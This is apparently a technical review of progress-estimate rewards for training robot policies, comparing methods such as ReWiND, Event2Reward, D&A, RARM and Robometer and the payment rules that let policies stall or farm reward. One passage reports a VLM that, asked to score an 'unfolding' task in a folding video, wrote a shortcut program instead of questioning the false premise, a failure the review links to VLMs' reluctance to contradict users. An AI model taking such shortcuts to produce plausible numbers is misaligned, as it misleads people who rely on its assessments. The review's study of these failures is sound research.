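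| Version | Correlation with time, training demonstrations | Correlation with time, new tasks | Ranking of rollouts, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewinding | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| With the position of every frame as an input | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Without rewinding, the average gap in reward between neighbouring groups of rollouts also fell, from 0.41 to 0.27. Correlation with time on the training demonstrations was perfect with or without rewinding, so it did not reflect this difference.

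The last row of the table shows a trained network taking the same shortcut that Ma and colleagues found in ready-made VLMs. When the network received each frame's position in the video, its estimates followed time more closely on new demonstrations but ranked failures less well. The full method marks only the first frame's position.

On eight new simulated tasks, policies trained with ReWiND succeeded 79% of the time, about twice as often as with the best rival reward. On five real tasks, an hour of practice raised average success from 12% to 68%. A person watched the robot during this practice, gave a bonus for success and ended the rollout when the task was done, so the improvement was not due to the learned reward alone. The comparison with and without rewinding measured how well the reward ranked recorded rollouts, so it does not show how much rewinding contributed to these success rates.

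Like Robo-Dopamine's reversed pairs, rewound videos can show the drawer closing but not the open upper drawer. Zhang and colleagues cover the open upper drawer only if their mismatched pairs happen to include a video of one drawer with an instruction for another.

### Learning from real setbacks

Real failures would fill this gap, but they are hard to label. If a robot drops a cup on its way to a shelf, nobody can say whether the task is now 15% or 30% complete. It is easy to say that less is complete than before the drop. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, train a progress estimator on judgements of this kind. Smooth successful recordings still get time labels. In other recordings, annotators mark four types of event, each of which limits what the estimates may be:

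| Event | Drawer example | Limit on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | The robot pauses with the drawer half open, then continues | Within 0.02 of the value when the pause began |
| Setback with recovery | The drawer slides shut and the robot reopens it | Lower during the setback than before it and after the recovery |
| No further progress | The robot gets the drawer half open and never any further | No higher than the value at the half-open point |
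| Setback without recovery | The robot pushes the drawer shut and the recording ends | At least 0.1 lower than before the setback |

Training penalises violations. For a setback without recovery, with p₀ for the estimate before and p₁ for the estimate after, the penalty is

max(0, p₁ − p₀ + 0.1)².

If the half-open drawer has an estimate of 0.5 and the shut drawer 0.55, the penalty is 0.15², or 0.0225. The penalty is zero once the shut drawer's estimate is 0.4 or lower. These limits compare two moments of the same rollout, but the model learns from them to estimate absolute progress.

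The annotated collection has about 73,000 real robot recordings, almost two thirds of them failures. The researchers trained on about 62,000 and kept the rest for validation and testing. GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators marked the events independently. Nie and colleagues report how often the two agreed for part of the collection, where they chose the same main type of event in 88% of recordings and reviewers examined the conflicts.

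To isolate the effect of the event limits, the researchers started from one estimator trained on time labels and continued its training in several ways. They then trained policies on four simulated household tasks with each version and averaged the success rate over the course of training:

- 19.6% with time labels only
- 19.4% with time labels and preferences between whole attempts
- 36.7% with time labels and event limits

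The preferences and the event limits came from the same extra recordings. A preference for a successful attempt over a failed one does not show when the failed one went wrong, and a successful attempt can also contain setbacks. The event limits supply the timing of these failures and setbacks. When the researchers kept the mix of recordings but switched the limits off, the figure was 19.1%, so the gain did not come from the mix.

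The event limits did not work without time labels. When a model continued training on the limits alone, its estimates varied by only 0.002 within an average recording, too little to guide a policy. Ordering moments, like ordering images, does not determine the size of a reward, whereas the time labels set the scale despite their faults.

The repair is also far from complete. In 46 held-out recordings of setbacks without recovery, the combined model satisfied 54% of the limits, up from 42% with time labels only. The model whose estimates barely changed satisfied 59%, so this measure is unlikely to have required a drop of 0.1. If it checked only the direction of change, 54% is little better than guessing.

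The full system uses a newer VLM and much more data. Its policies received a true reward for success plus the change in estimated progress. Across four groups of ten simulated tasks, it beat the best of Robometer, Robo-Dopamine and the success reward alone in each group by 10 to 14 percentage points. In two of the groups, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine both did worse than the success reward alone, sometimes only slightly, so a learned progress reward can be worse than none. On real robots, after 30 minutes of training, Event2Reward's policies succeeded in 60% of attempts at three insertion tasks, compared with 38% for Robometer, and in 90% of attempts at three tasks of moving or pressing objects, compared with 82%.

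The large annotated collection explains only a small part of this lead. In the one group where Nie and colleagues tested Event2Reward without training on it, success fell from 72% to 70%, still above Robometer's 61%. Both versions of Event2Reward had also trained on 200 recordings of the target tasks, some with marked events, and this smaller set may have contributed more to the lead.

### Describing the video before scoring it

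Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *D&A* that VLMs with no training on robot data, which they call zero-shot estimators, often report progress in failed attempts because the question implies success. The prompt names a task and asks how far the robot has got with it. Training on human feedback makes VLMs less likely to contradict a user, so they look for signs of the named task. TOPReward's prompt even states that the video shows the robot completing the task. GVL has a different problem. It has the VLM sort the frames of one video by progress, so some frames must come last even if the robot achieves nothing.

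In the researchers' example, a robot folds a shirt, and the prompt asks GPT-5.3 to score how well it is "unfolding the shirt". GPT-5.3 wrote a short program that measured how much successive frames differed, so any movement counted as progress. This shows a VLM failing to check the prompt's premise, but it is weaker evidence that the VLM did so because it was reluctant to contradict the user. It may just have taken the quickest way to produce numbers.

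D&A stands for "describe and assess", and it splits the work between separate queries:

1. The VLM receives the video and the instruction and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. It receives the video and this list, without the instruction, and describes what happens in each frame.
3. It receives the instruction and the descriptions, without the video. It writes down what the scene would look like if the task were fully complete, then gives each frame a percentage measured against that definition.

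For the drawer task, the definition might be "the middle drawer is open". If the descriptions say the upper drawer slides out and the middle one stays shut, progress should stay at 0. The last prompt also forbids replacing an object in the instruction with a similar one from the scene. The progress estimate depends on the description naming the right drawer, so the VLM needs the list of objects.

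Memmel and colleagues tested the parts on attempts of different quality, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the final scores put every pair of attempts in the right order and −1 if they reverse every pair. Asking for progress directly gave 0.49. Writing down a definition of success first raised this to 0.56. Adding the separate description without the list of objects lowered it to 0.46, because the descriptions left out things that mattered for the task. With all three parts it was 0.63. (The paper's text states larger gains than these figures from its table of results.)

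The researchers also collected 54 attempts at 14 new tasks, half of them failures. On these, VOC and the ability to rank attempts came apart:

| Method | VOC | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, frames in order | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| D&A | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| TOPReward | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| GVL | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The direct question, which GVL was meant to replace, had the highest VOC. It also ranked attempts better than GVL and TOPReward, so the newer VLM behind it (Gemini 3 Flash) may be less prone to the straight-line shortcut than Gemini 1.5 Pro was. TOPReward ran on a small open VLM here, so its results are hard to compare with the rest. In one attempt at pressing the Enter key, the gripper stopped just short of the key. D&A's final score for this attempt was near 0, while RoboReward and SOLE-R1, two reward models trained on robot data, scored it as a success.

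The advantage over asking the VLM directly shrinks with stronger VLMs. It was smaller with GPT-6 Astra, and with Gemini 4 Argon it disappeared on a public benchmark but remained on the researchers' own tasks. The researchers suspect that Argon's training data included the benchmark.

The most relevant result for exploitation comes from a real robot arm told to "put the fruit in the bowl". At first the arm kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of the banana, and it succeeded in 10% of attempts. D&A gave the attempts with the cone a reward of 0, and after about 90 minutes of training the robot succeeded every time. TOPReward gave high rewards for both objects, and success ended at 5%. The experiment covered only one task, and a banana and a cone are easier to tell apart than two drawers.

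D&A needs the whole video, so it can compute the reward only after a rollout has ended. In the researchers' timings, it took between 24 and 58 seconds per attempt. D&A also can't measure anything that the description leaves out, such as small distances.

### What the anchors correct

These methods all produce a number for a moment of a rollout, and they differ in what fixes the ends of the scale:

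| Method | What fixes 0 | What fixes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GVL | The first frame of the rollout | The VLM's own idea of completion |
| TOPReward, rescaled | The lowest score in the rollout | The highest score in the rollout |
| Time labels | The start of a demonstration | The end of a demonstration |
| D&A | No progress towards the written definition | The written definition of success |

GVL's prompt states that the first frame is 0% complete, which removes some of the error that all images share. For example, a VLM that would otherwise score every image 0.3 too low can't do so when the first score is fixed. GVL therefore gets part of the benefit of comparing images, even though the VLM outputs absolute numbers.

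The open upper drawer differs from the first frame just as much as the open middle drawer does, so an anchor at the start can't expose the mistake. The upper anchor can, but only if it distinguishes the two drawers and doesn't depend on the rollout. Rescaled TOPReward fails this requirement because every rollout reaches 1 at some point. D&A comes closest to meeting it. With time labels, the upper anchor is based on how the demonstrations ended, and it can shift on a new task. Zhang and colleagues decided against treating a high ReWiND estimate as a sign of success because the range of its estimates varied between unseen tasks.

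Anchors correct some weaknesses of an absolute score, but a progress estimate still has the others, including sensitivity to the camera and the wording of the prompt. Even good anchors leave errors in the middle of the scale. In one of Memmel and colleagues' examples, a robot failed to turn on a light bulb. D&A's estimate rose to 30% while the gripper rested on the switch without moving it, rose again to 25% near the plug, and ended at 0. Rewarding the level of the estimate would give this attempt a total of 2.5 over its 16 estimates, whereas rewarding the change would give it a total of 0.

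## Paying for the level of progress or for its change

Even a perfect progress estimate can train a policy that never finishes. Suppose the middle drawer is 90% open, the estimator correctly gives 0.9, and the episode ends as soon as the drawer is fully open. The discount factor is 0.99. Under reward for level, finishing at once is worth 1, because the robot gets one last payment and the episode stops. Holding the drawer at 90% forever is worth

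0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.99² × 0.9 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90.

The best policy is therefore to stall at 90%. Better perception can't fix this, since every estimate in the example is already right.

### When stalling pays

Stalling yields more reward than finishing here because success ends the episode. If the robot kept receiving a reward of 1 per step once the drawer was open, finishing would yield 100 and holding the drawer at 90% would yield 90. But in real-robot training such as ReWiND's, a person ends the rollout once the task is done.

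A success bonus removes the incentive to stall only if it is large compared with the progress reward. *MARVL* (2026) describes a common recipe that adds a VLM score, multiplied by a weight ρ, to a task reward of 1 for success. If the score is a progress estimate, finishing the drawer earns 1 + ρ and holding it earns 90ρ. Stalling therefore earns more once ρ exceeds 1/89, or about 0.011.

The same problem can occur without any estimation error. *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb. The simulator's state shows whether the new bulb is in its socket, but the robot receives the bonus for this only once. The bulb stays in the socket, so a bonus at every step would reward the robot for waiting until time runs out.

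A simple remedy is a step penalty, which Robometer's reward also includes. If the policy receives progress minus 1, holding the drawer at 90% earns −0.1 per step, or −10 in total, while finishing earns 0. But the penalty also makes other ways of ending the episode more attractive. Suppose the drawer is only 10% open and opening it takes 20 more steps, with progress rising evenly. The rewards for those steps total about −8. If knocking over the chest ends the episode, doing so immediately gives a total above −1, so the designer has to add a separate penalty for failure. The step penalty is the additive constant that comparisons of equal-length segments leave undetermined, and setting it too high or too low changes the best policy.

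### Paying the change and nothing else

Another remedy is reward for change. With Φ₀, Φ₁, … for the estimates and no discounting, the payments over a rollout of T steps add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = Φ_T − Φ₀.

All the intermediate estimates cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum. The robot therefore gets no net reward for standing still, or for opening the drawer and shutting it again, however often it does so. Bushuyeu and colleagues chose this rule for moving the ladder and handling the bulbs because it reflects where an episode ended rather than the best point it reached.

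Only the start and end count, so mistaking the upper drawer for the middle one still pays in full.

Discounting brings some of the reward for level back. When later payments count for less, the estimates no longer cancel exactly, and the total for an endless rollout becomes

−Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …).

The sum in the second bracket is the return under reward for level. Tan and colleagues conclude that plain differences encourage a policy to stagnate at high progress. But the incentive is much weaker than under reward for level, because the formula treats a finished task as if its progress stayed at 1 forever. In the drawer example, finishing earns 0.1 and holding earns 0.

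Stalling can earn more reward than finishing when the last move is risky. Suppose the drawer is at 90%, and an attempt to finish succeeds with probability p and otherwise returns it to 0 for good. The attempt has an expected reward of 0.1p − 0.9(1 − p), or p − 0.9. Holding earns 0, so the best policy leaves the drawer at 90% unless p is greater than 0.9.

This matches what Tan and colleagues describe in the Robo-Dopamine ablation where success fell by more than half. With the plain change as the reward, the policy learned to reach "good-enough" states and stagnated there. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to observing stalling directly, but the paper reports only the success rate, not the number of stalled rollouts or the time spent in such states. The plain-change reward, as defined in the paper, also has no bonus for completion. If the ablation used it in that form, the missing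 bonus could explain much of the drop.

*Grana* (2026) also rewards plain changes in progress, summing them with a discount over short sequences of actions. Its policy learns from recordings, so it has less opportunity to find a place to stall.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of payment that removes this distortion. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they start from a task reward that already defines the right behaviour and add

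F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every move from state s to state s′. The function Φ, which they call a potential, can be any function of the state. With a progress estimate as the potential, the policy receives the task reward plus the discounted next progress minus the current progress.

The extra γ makes the discounted payments telescope:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀.

According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Φ₀ does not depend on the policy, and γᵀΦ_T shrinks to zero in a rollout that never ends. When rollouts do end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to 0. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. This condition came after the 1999 theorem, according to *A Unified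 Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In both cases, every policy gets its ordinary task return minus the same Φ₀, so the best policy stays the best.

In the drawer example, finishing at once earns 1 + 0.99 × 0 − 0.9, or 0.1. Holding the drawer earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9, or −0.009, at every step, which adds up to −0.9. The table compares this with the other payments:

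| Payment | Finish at once | Hold at 90% forever |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 90 |
| Level minus 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Plain change | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shaping with a completion reward of 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Shaping alone | −0.9 | −0.9 |

With the completion reward, finishing is better than holding by exactly 1, the value of that reward. The risky attempt is now worth p − 0.9 and holding is worth −0.9, so the attempt is better if it has any chance of success. Shaping preserves the incentives of the task reward but doesn't add a goal, so without the completion reward both choices are worth −0.9 and the policy has no reason to finish.

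Over an endless rollout, the small deductions for standing still add up to only 0.9, the same amount that finishing deducts in a single step, so they don't penalize stalling relative to finishing. They are easily mistaken for such a penalty because they do lower the reward at each step without progress. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which uses potentials to train language agents, describes the deduction as mildly discouraging those steps.

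Ng and colleagues also proved that adding any other reward for moves between states can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who adds one needs to know more about the environment to be sure that the best policy stays the same.

### Where the guarantee stops

Implementations differ in how they handle the final step. In Nie and colleagues' Event2Reward, the final potential is 0, as the theory requires. *AtomicRL* (2026) instead sets the shaping reward to 0 on the final step, including when time runs out, so the potential from the previous step is never subtracted. A ten-step rollout that starts at 0 and times out at 0.9 would keep a credit of about 0.8 even though it failed. AtomicRL adjusts the weight of the shaping reward during training, so the size of this effect depends on the schedule.

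In its original form, the theorem also needs one value per state. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) defines progress this way, as independent of the path that led to a state, and people's judgements roughly fit the definition. In one of its studies, 18 people rated a tea-making robot's progress from 0 to 100. The average final rating was 91.5 for a flawless attempt and 94.1 for one in which the robot missed the stirrer and went back for it. Another 18 people gave the same attempts ordinary scores, which were lower for the attempt with the detour, averaging 82.0 compared with 95.1 for the flawless one.

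Robo-Dopamine's estimates depend partly on earlier estimates from the same rollout, so the current state alone does not determine them. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that use the history of states. The sum telescopes for any series of numbers, as long as each step subtracts the same number the previous step added.

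A larger limitation is that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only for the task reward the designer supplies, even if that reward is faulty. Robo-Dopamine's completion bonus depends on the same progress estimate as the shaping, so if the model misidentifies the drawer, the task reward is wrong too.

### Using a VLM's preferences as the potential

When the task reward is accurate, even a poor judge should do limited harm. Müller and Kudenko tested this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Their method, VLM-PBRS, uses a utility like RL-VLM-F's as the potential and adds the resulting shaping reward to the simulator's true success reward.

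The program maps each image's utility to the range from 0 to 1, multiplies it by 0.9 and uses the result as the potential, except in terminal states, where the potential is 0. The factor of 0.9 keeps the reward for reaching the goal positive. If the potential just before the goal were 1.5, the step into a terminal goal state would give a reward of 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. The best policy would be the same, but a policy that reached the goal for the first time would be penalized for it.

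The researchers used four MetaWorld tasks and three in a simulated kitchen, with five training runs each. They compared VLM-PBRS with the success reward alone and with RL-VLM-F, to which they also added the success reward. The two VLM methods therefore differed mainly in how they used the learned utilities, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of rewarding the level of progress against rewarding its change.

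Agents learned faster with VLM-PBRS than with the success reward alone on every task, though only slightly faster on two. RL-VLM-F did similarly well at opening a window and a microwave, but interfered with learning on three tasks: pressing a button, turning on a burner and switching on a light. Müller and Kudenko attribute this to labelling errors, which can change the best policy under RL-VLM-F but not under VLM-PBRS. The experiments don't show whether the policies were stalling. Episodes had a fixed length and the true reward was 1 for every step spent at the goal, so a policy had no reason to avoid finishing to prolong the episode.

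The labels, which came from two small open VLMs, were poor. The table shows how often they were correct for each task. Always choosing the same position would have been correct 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% |
| Switch on a light | 60.4% |
| Press a button | 59.4% |
| Open a window | 54.7% |
| Open a door | 48.5% |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% |

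On the MetaWorld tasks, the VLM chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Its labels for the door and drawer tasks were no better than guessing, but VLM-PBRS still did slightly better than the success reward alone.

Another test, on the door-opening task, replaced the VLM with a program that gave correct labels a chosen share of the time. Even when every label was wrong, the policies learned to maximise the true reward. They started more slowly than policies trained on the success reward alone but later overtook them, perhaps because the shaping increased exploration. Labels had to be about 60% correct before they clearly sped up learning.

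This is strong evidence that shaping limits the damage from a bad judge, but the result depends on the simulator detecting success correctly. A robot in a real kitchen needs another way to detect success. If a VLM does this too, a policy can exploit its mistakes in detecting success instead.

### Change rewards that a policy can farm

Many rewards described as progress rewards are not differences of a potential, and a policy can collect some of them repeatedly without getting closer to the goal. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known "bugs" in reward design to this problem.

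In this hypothetical example, a robot opens a drawer in ten equal steps and can shut it in one, and all its progress estimates are correct. The totals below are calculated from the reward rules without discounting and are not experimental results.

| Payment at each step | Opens it and stops | Opens it to 90% and holds for 100 steps | Opens and slams it once | Opens and slams it ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
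| Level | 5.5 | 94.5 | 5.5 | 55 |
| Plain change | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rises only | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| +1 for a rise, −1 for a fall | 10 | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| Size of each new high | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 for each new high | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Rewarding only rises in progress avoids punishing the robot for exploring, but after every slam the robot can earn the reward for opening again. A reward of +1 for each rise and −1 for each fall punishes the slam only once, while the robot collects ten rewards for the small steps before it. Half of VLM-AR3L's reward works this way. It compares each image with the one from 16 steps earlier, which lengthens the punishment, so by the same arithmetic the opening would have to take more than about 32 steps for a cycle to yield a net gain.

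Intransitive comparisons can also let a policy earn reward by going in circles. Suppose a judge prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and the policy gets +1 for each move to a preferred state. The policy can then earn 3 per lap of the three states, without limit. Differences of a potential don't allow this, because they cancel around any loop. Rewarding loops is a weakness when the task is to open a drawer, but it is why the relative reward worked in RingWorld, where the task was to keep going round.

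Robo-Dopamine's judgements of change could also contain such loops. The method limits their effect by first converting the judgements into a progress value between 0 and 1. Without discounting, changes in that value can't add up to more than 1 over a rollout, whatever path the robot takes.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a policy learned to exploit a per-step reward. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. A language model had written a reward that included 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high reward while succeeding in only about 5% of attempts. No VLM judged images here, and the faulty reward was for movement rather than estimated progress, but the result shows that a policy can learn to collect a repeatable reward instead of completing the task.

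### Paying only for new highs

The last two rules in the table give reward only when progress exceeds its previous maximum in the rollout, which stops a policy from farming. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) rewards the increase over the previous maximum and points out that a single overestimate can limit later reward. In its example, five successive estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, and the 0.9 is a false peak. The robot receives 0.8 for that peak and can then receive at most another 0.1, even if it completes the task.

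Their remedy compares each estimate with the median of its neighbours after the rollout. The neighbours of the 0.9 have a median of 0.15, so the program treats the 0.9 as an error and gives no reward for it. The later rise to 0.2 then gets a reward of 0.1. This works for isolated peaks, but if the robot opens the upper drawer and leaves it open, the estimates all stay high and pass the filter.

The policy had little chance to exploit the reward, which applied only during the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps and served only to initialise the network that predicts future reward. The rest of the training relied on task success and on how certain the policy was of its actions.

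Bushuyeu and colleagues object that rewarding new highs in progress does not penalize setbacks. A robot could carry the old bulb almost to the disposal crate, drop it there and keep nearly all the progress reward. They reward new highs only while the robot is climbing the ladder, where a fall ends the episode and brings its own penalty. Their argument rests on reasoning about the design, since they did not train a policy on the reward.

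Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, pay +1 for each new high but add a test of confidence. Their reward model is a small video-comparison network, not a VLM, and it learned from ordinary videos. For a new task, it needs one successful demonstration and works as follows:

1. The program cuts the demonstration into overlapping clips of five frames and gives each a progress value according to its position in time.
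2. During training, it compares the robot's latest five frames with every clip and finds the best match.
3. If the match is strong enough, and its progress value is above the previous maximum, the robot gets +1 and the maximum rises.
4. Otherwise the robot gets 0 and the maximum stays the same.

Comparisons among the demonstration's own clips determine how strong a match must be. The researchers use the confidence test because they observed that failures tend to show up as the loss of any good match rather than as a clear step backwards.

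The test made a large difference in one example, where Yang and colleagues counted the new highs in a successful and a failed attempt at folding cloth. They applied the +1 rule to every model they compared.

| Reward model | Reward for the failure as a share of reward for the success |
|---|---|
| RARM | 50% |
| VIP, an older visual reward model | 82% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 84% |
| Robometer | 88% |
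| GVL | 97% |
| RARM without the confidence test | 189% |

Without the test, the failed attempt received almost twice as much reward as the successful one. Rewarding only new highs therefore prevents a robot from collecting extra reward by repeating a loop, but does little against false progress. The example is a single pair of attempts chosen to illustrate the method, with no record for either of how the rewards changed over training.

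RARM led on nine simulated tasks, where every method also received a signal for task success. One competing version used the raw similarity between the robot's frames and the best-matching clip as the reward at every step. Its weaker results are not clear evidence against rewarding the level of progress, because it differs from RARM in what it measures as well as in how it turns that measurement into reward. It rewards resemblance to any part of the demonstration, including the beginning, so a robot that never leaves its starting position can match the opening clip very well.

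On a real two-armed robot, the researchers trained with each reward for 90 rollouts and then tested the policy 30 times per task:

| Task | Before training | Success reward only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

These gains come from the whole system, since the rewards differ in their estimators as well as their payment rules. In a simulated recovery test, the researchers pushed the arm off course during an attempt. A 20 cm push cut success from 95.6% to 48.2% for RARM and from 48.8% to 23.7% for Robometer. Both lost about half their successes, so RARM's lead after the push may come more from better overall performance than from better recovery.

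Yang and colleagues acknowledge that repetitive tasks remain difficult, because similar-looking moments can belong to different stages of the demonstration. The reward rule also causes difficulty when a robot has to redo lost work. If the robot drops an object at 80% progress, it gets no more reward until it passes 80% again.

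## Training one reward model on progress and on comparisons

A reward can only be as good as the progress estimates it is computed from, whatever rule converts them into reward. Nie and colleagues improved such estimates by using real failures in which annotators marked stalls and setbacks. Ranking whole attempts takes even less work than marking these events.

### Why failures are easier to rank than to label

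If a robot stops with a drawer only a third open, time-based progress labels are wrong, and correcting them means choosing a progress value for every frame. Ranking the attempt below a successful one needs no new labels, because many datasets already record which attempts succeeded.

*Robometer*, published in March 2026, presents a general-purpose reward model that learns from progress labels on successful recordings and from comparisons that can include failures. In some collections, operators stopped recording successful attempts at widely varying times after the task was done, so elapsed time is a poor progress label. The researchers used those collections only for comparisons.

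Their dataset has about 1.06 million recordings of people and of 21 types of robot. About 140,000 come from collections that mix successes and failures, and almost three quarters of these are simulated. In one collection, a VLM had labelled which attempts succeeded, and the researchers used another VLM to filter out 45% of the recordings. Some of the comparisons therefore rest on a VLM's absolute judgements, including its mistakes.

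### One network with three outputs

Robometer builds on the VLM Qwen3-VL-4B. In training it receives an instruction and two videos. Each video has eight frames, so its length can't reveal which attempt was better. The network has three outputs:

- Progress: an estimate from 0 to 1 after every frame of the first video, computed from the instruction and the frames so far.
- Success: the probability, at the same moments, that the task is complete.
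- Preference: the probability, after both videos, that the first one carries out the instruction better.

Training minimises the sum of three losses, L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ. The preference loss has the same form as RL-VLM-F's, but Robometer computes the preference probability from both videos together instead of from two separate utilities. For progress, the network predicts a distribution over ten bins between 0 and 1, and the mean of this distribution is the progress estimate. The progress loss compares the distribution with the time-based label. The success loss is binary cross-entropy, with extra weight for the rarer label.

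When the first video is a real failure without a progress label, the researchers switch off the progress loss, so the video trains the network only through the preference loss. During policy training, the network receives a single video, and the reward comes from the progress and success outputs, not the preference output. The comparisons can therefore improve the reward only by changing the parts of the network that all three outputs share.

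### Where the pairs come from

The training program builds its pairs in three ways:

- Different quality: two attempts at the same task, such as a success and a failure. Two failures can form a pair if people have scored how far each one got.
- Different instructions: two videos of different tasks with the instruction for only one of them. The matching video wins, and every frame of the other gets a progress label of 0.
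- Rewound video: a stretch of a successful recording against a version that is rewound as in ReWiND or runs wholly backwards. The forward version wins.

In half of the pairs with different instructions, both members come from the same collection, so that the network can't just match the instruction to a familiar background. Like ReWiND's mismatched pairs, these pairs include the case of the wrong drawer only if the data contains both drawers.

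### What the comparisons add

The researchers tested rankings on six sets of videos from three universities, filmed in scenes that were absent from the training data. They measured rank agreement with Kendall's τ, as Memmel and colleagues did for D&A. If C pairs of attempts are in the right order, D are in the wrong order and N is the number of pairs,

τ = (C − D) / N.

Suppose a failed, a partly successful and a successful attempt at opening the drawer get final scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. Two pairs are in the right order and one is not, so τ is 1/3. This version of τ counts a tie as neither right nor wrong, so scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 would give a τ of 2/3. Without ties, a τ of 0.64 means that 82% of the pairs are in the right order.

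An ablation added the preferences first and the failed recordings second:

| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's τ | Final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and preferences, with failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Only the comparisons change between the first row and the second, and this step gives the larger gain. Ignoring ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs rises from about 65% to 77%, and then to 82% when the failures are added. Both steps improved τ in all six sets, so the gains are unlikely to be a fluke, even though four of the sets contain fewer than 40 videos each. Value-order correlation hardly changed. It uses only successful videos, so it can't detect that the progress-only model gave failures nearly the same final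 score as successes.

Removing only the pairs of different quality lowered τ from 0.64 to 0.59. Removing only the pairs with different instructions lowered it to 0.56, and removing only the rewound videos lowered it to 0.48. Artificial setbacks thus contributed more than real failures did. However, rewound videos and videos with mismatched instructions also have progress labels, so removing them removes those labels as well as the comparisons.

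When the researchers used a Bradley–Terry loss, which scores each video separately, τ was only 0.33, about the same as without preferences. They argue that the network learns more when it can relate the frames of one video to those of the other.

Despite that advantage in training, asking the trained network to compare two attempts does not seem to work better than subtracting their progress scores. On pairs of attempts of different quality, the preference output chose the better one 82.5% of the time, almost exactly the share that τ implies for the progress scores, though the two tests may not have used the same pairs. Both methods did far better than GPT-5 mini, which chose correctly 55.5% of the time when given RL-VLM-F's question and only the final image of each attempt.

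Better rankings also helped policies in a small simulated test, where they learned to close a drawer and a microwave faster with the full model than with either reduced version. But Nie and colleagues saw no benefit from such preferences with the same VLM. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the pairs differed. Nie and colleagues' policies also received the change in progress at each step as their reward, and better rankings of whole attempts may not improve that signal.

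### A grade for the whole attempt

The main rival in the robot experiments came from Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to grade a complete attempt from 1 to 5:

| Grade | State at the end of the attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
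| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

The score is absolute, and each level has a written definition. The training set has about 45,000 examples, drawn mostly from successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created failures from these demonstrations by cutting videos short or by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if it is to clean the pot. Language models and VLMs wrote and checked these instructions, while people checked only the test set.

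Training on artificial failures made the 4B model's grades much more accurate. On the test set, its grades were off by 0.85 points on average. Removing all the artificial failures from training raised the error to 1.45, and removing only the shortened videos raised it to 1.08. The 8B model's error was 0.67, slightly lower than GPT-5 mini's 0.69.

The 8B model also worked as a reward when the policy received the model's score only at the end of each attempt. On a real arm, success rose from 5% to 50% at placing a toy monkey on a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, the same policy reached 75% and 90%. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM that Google DeepMind had trained on robotics data, the policy reached 10% and 45%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored one attempt that left the drawer shut higher than another that opened it (5 versus 2).

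### The published recipe

Robometer combines the progress and success outputs into one reward. At each step, the policy receives the progress estimate minus 1, unless the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In that case, it receives the full progress estimate and the rollout ends. If the probability never exceeds 0.6, the rollout ends after 240 steps.

This rewards the current level of progress and adds a penalty for each step, which removes the incentive to stall but makes the total reward depend heavily on the success output. Suppose the task is to open the middle drawer, but the robot opens the upper one in 50 steps, and the model correctly keeps progress at 0 but wrongly predicts success. Without discounting, that rollout earns −49, while 240 steps in which nothing happens earn −240. Opening the middle drawer in 100 steps, with progress rising evenly, earns −48.5. A false success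 can therefore earn about as much as a slower real one, even when every progress estimate is right.

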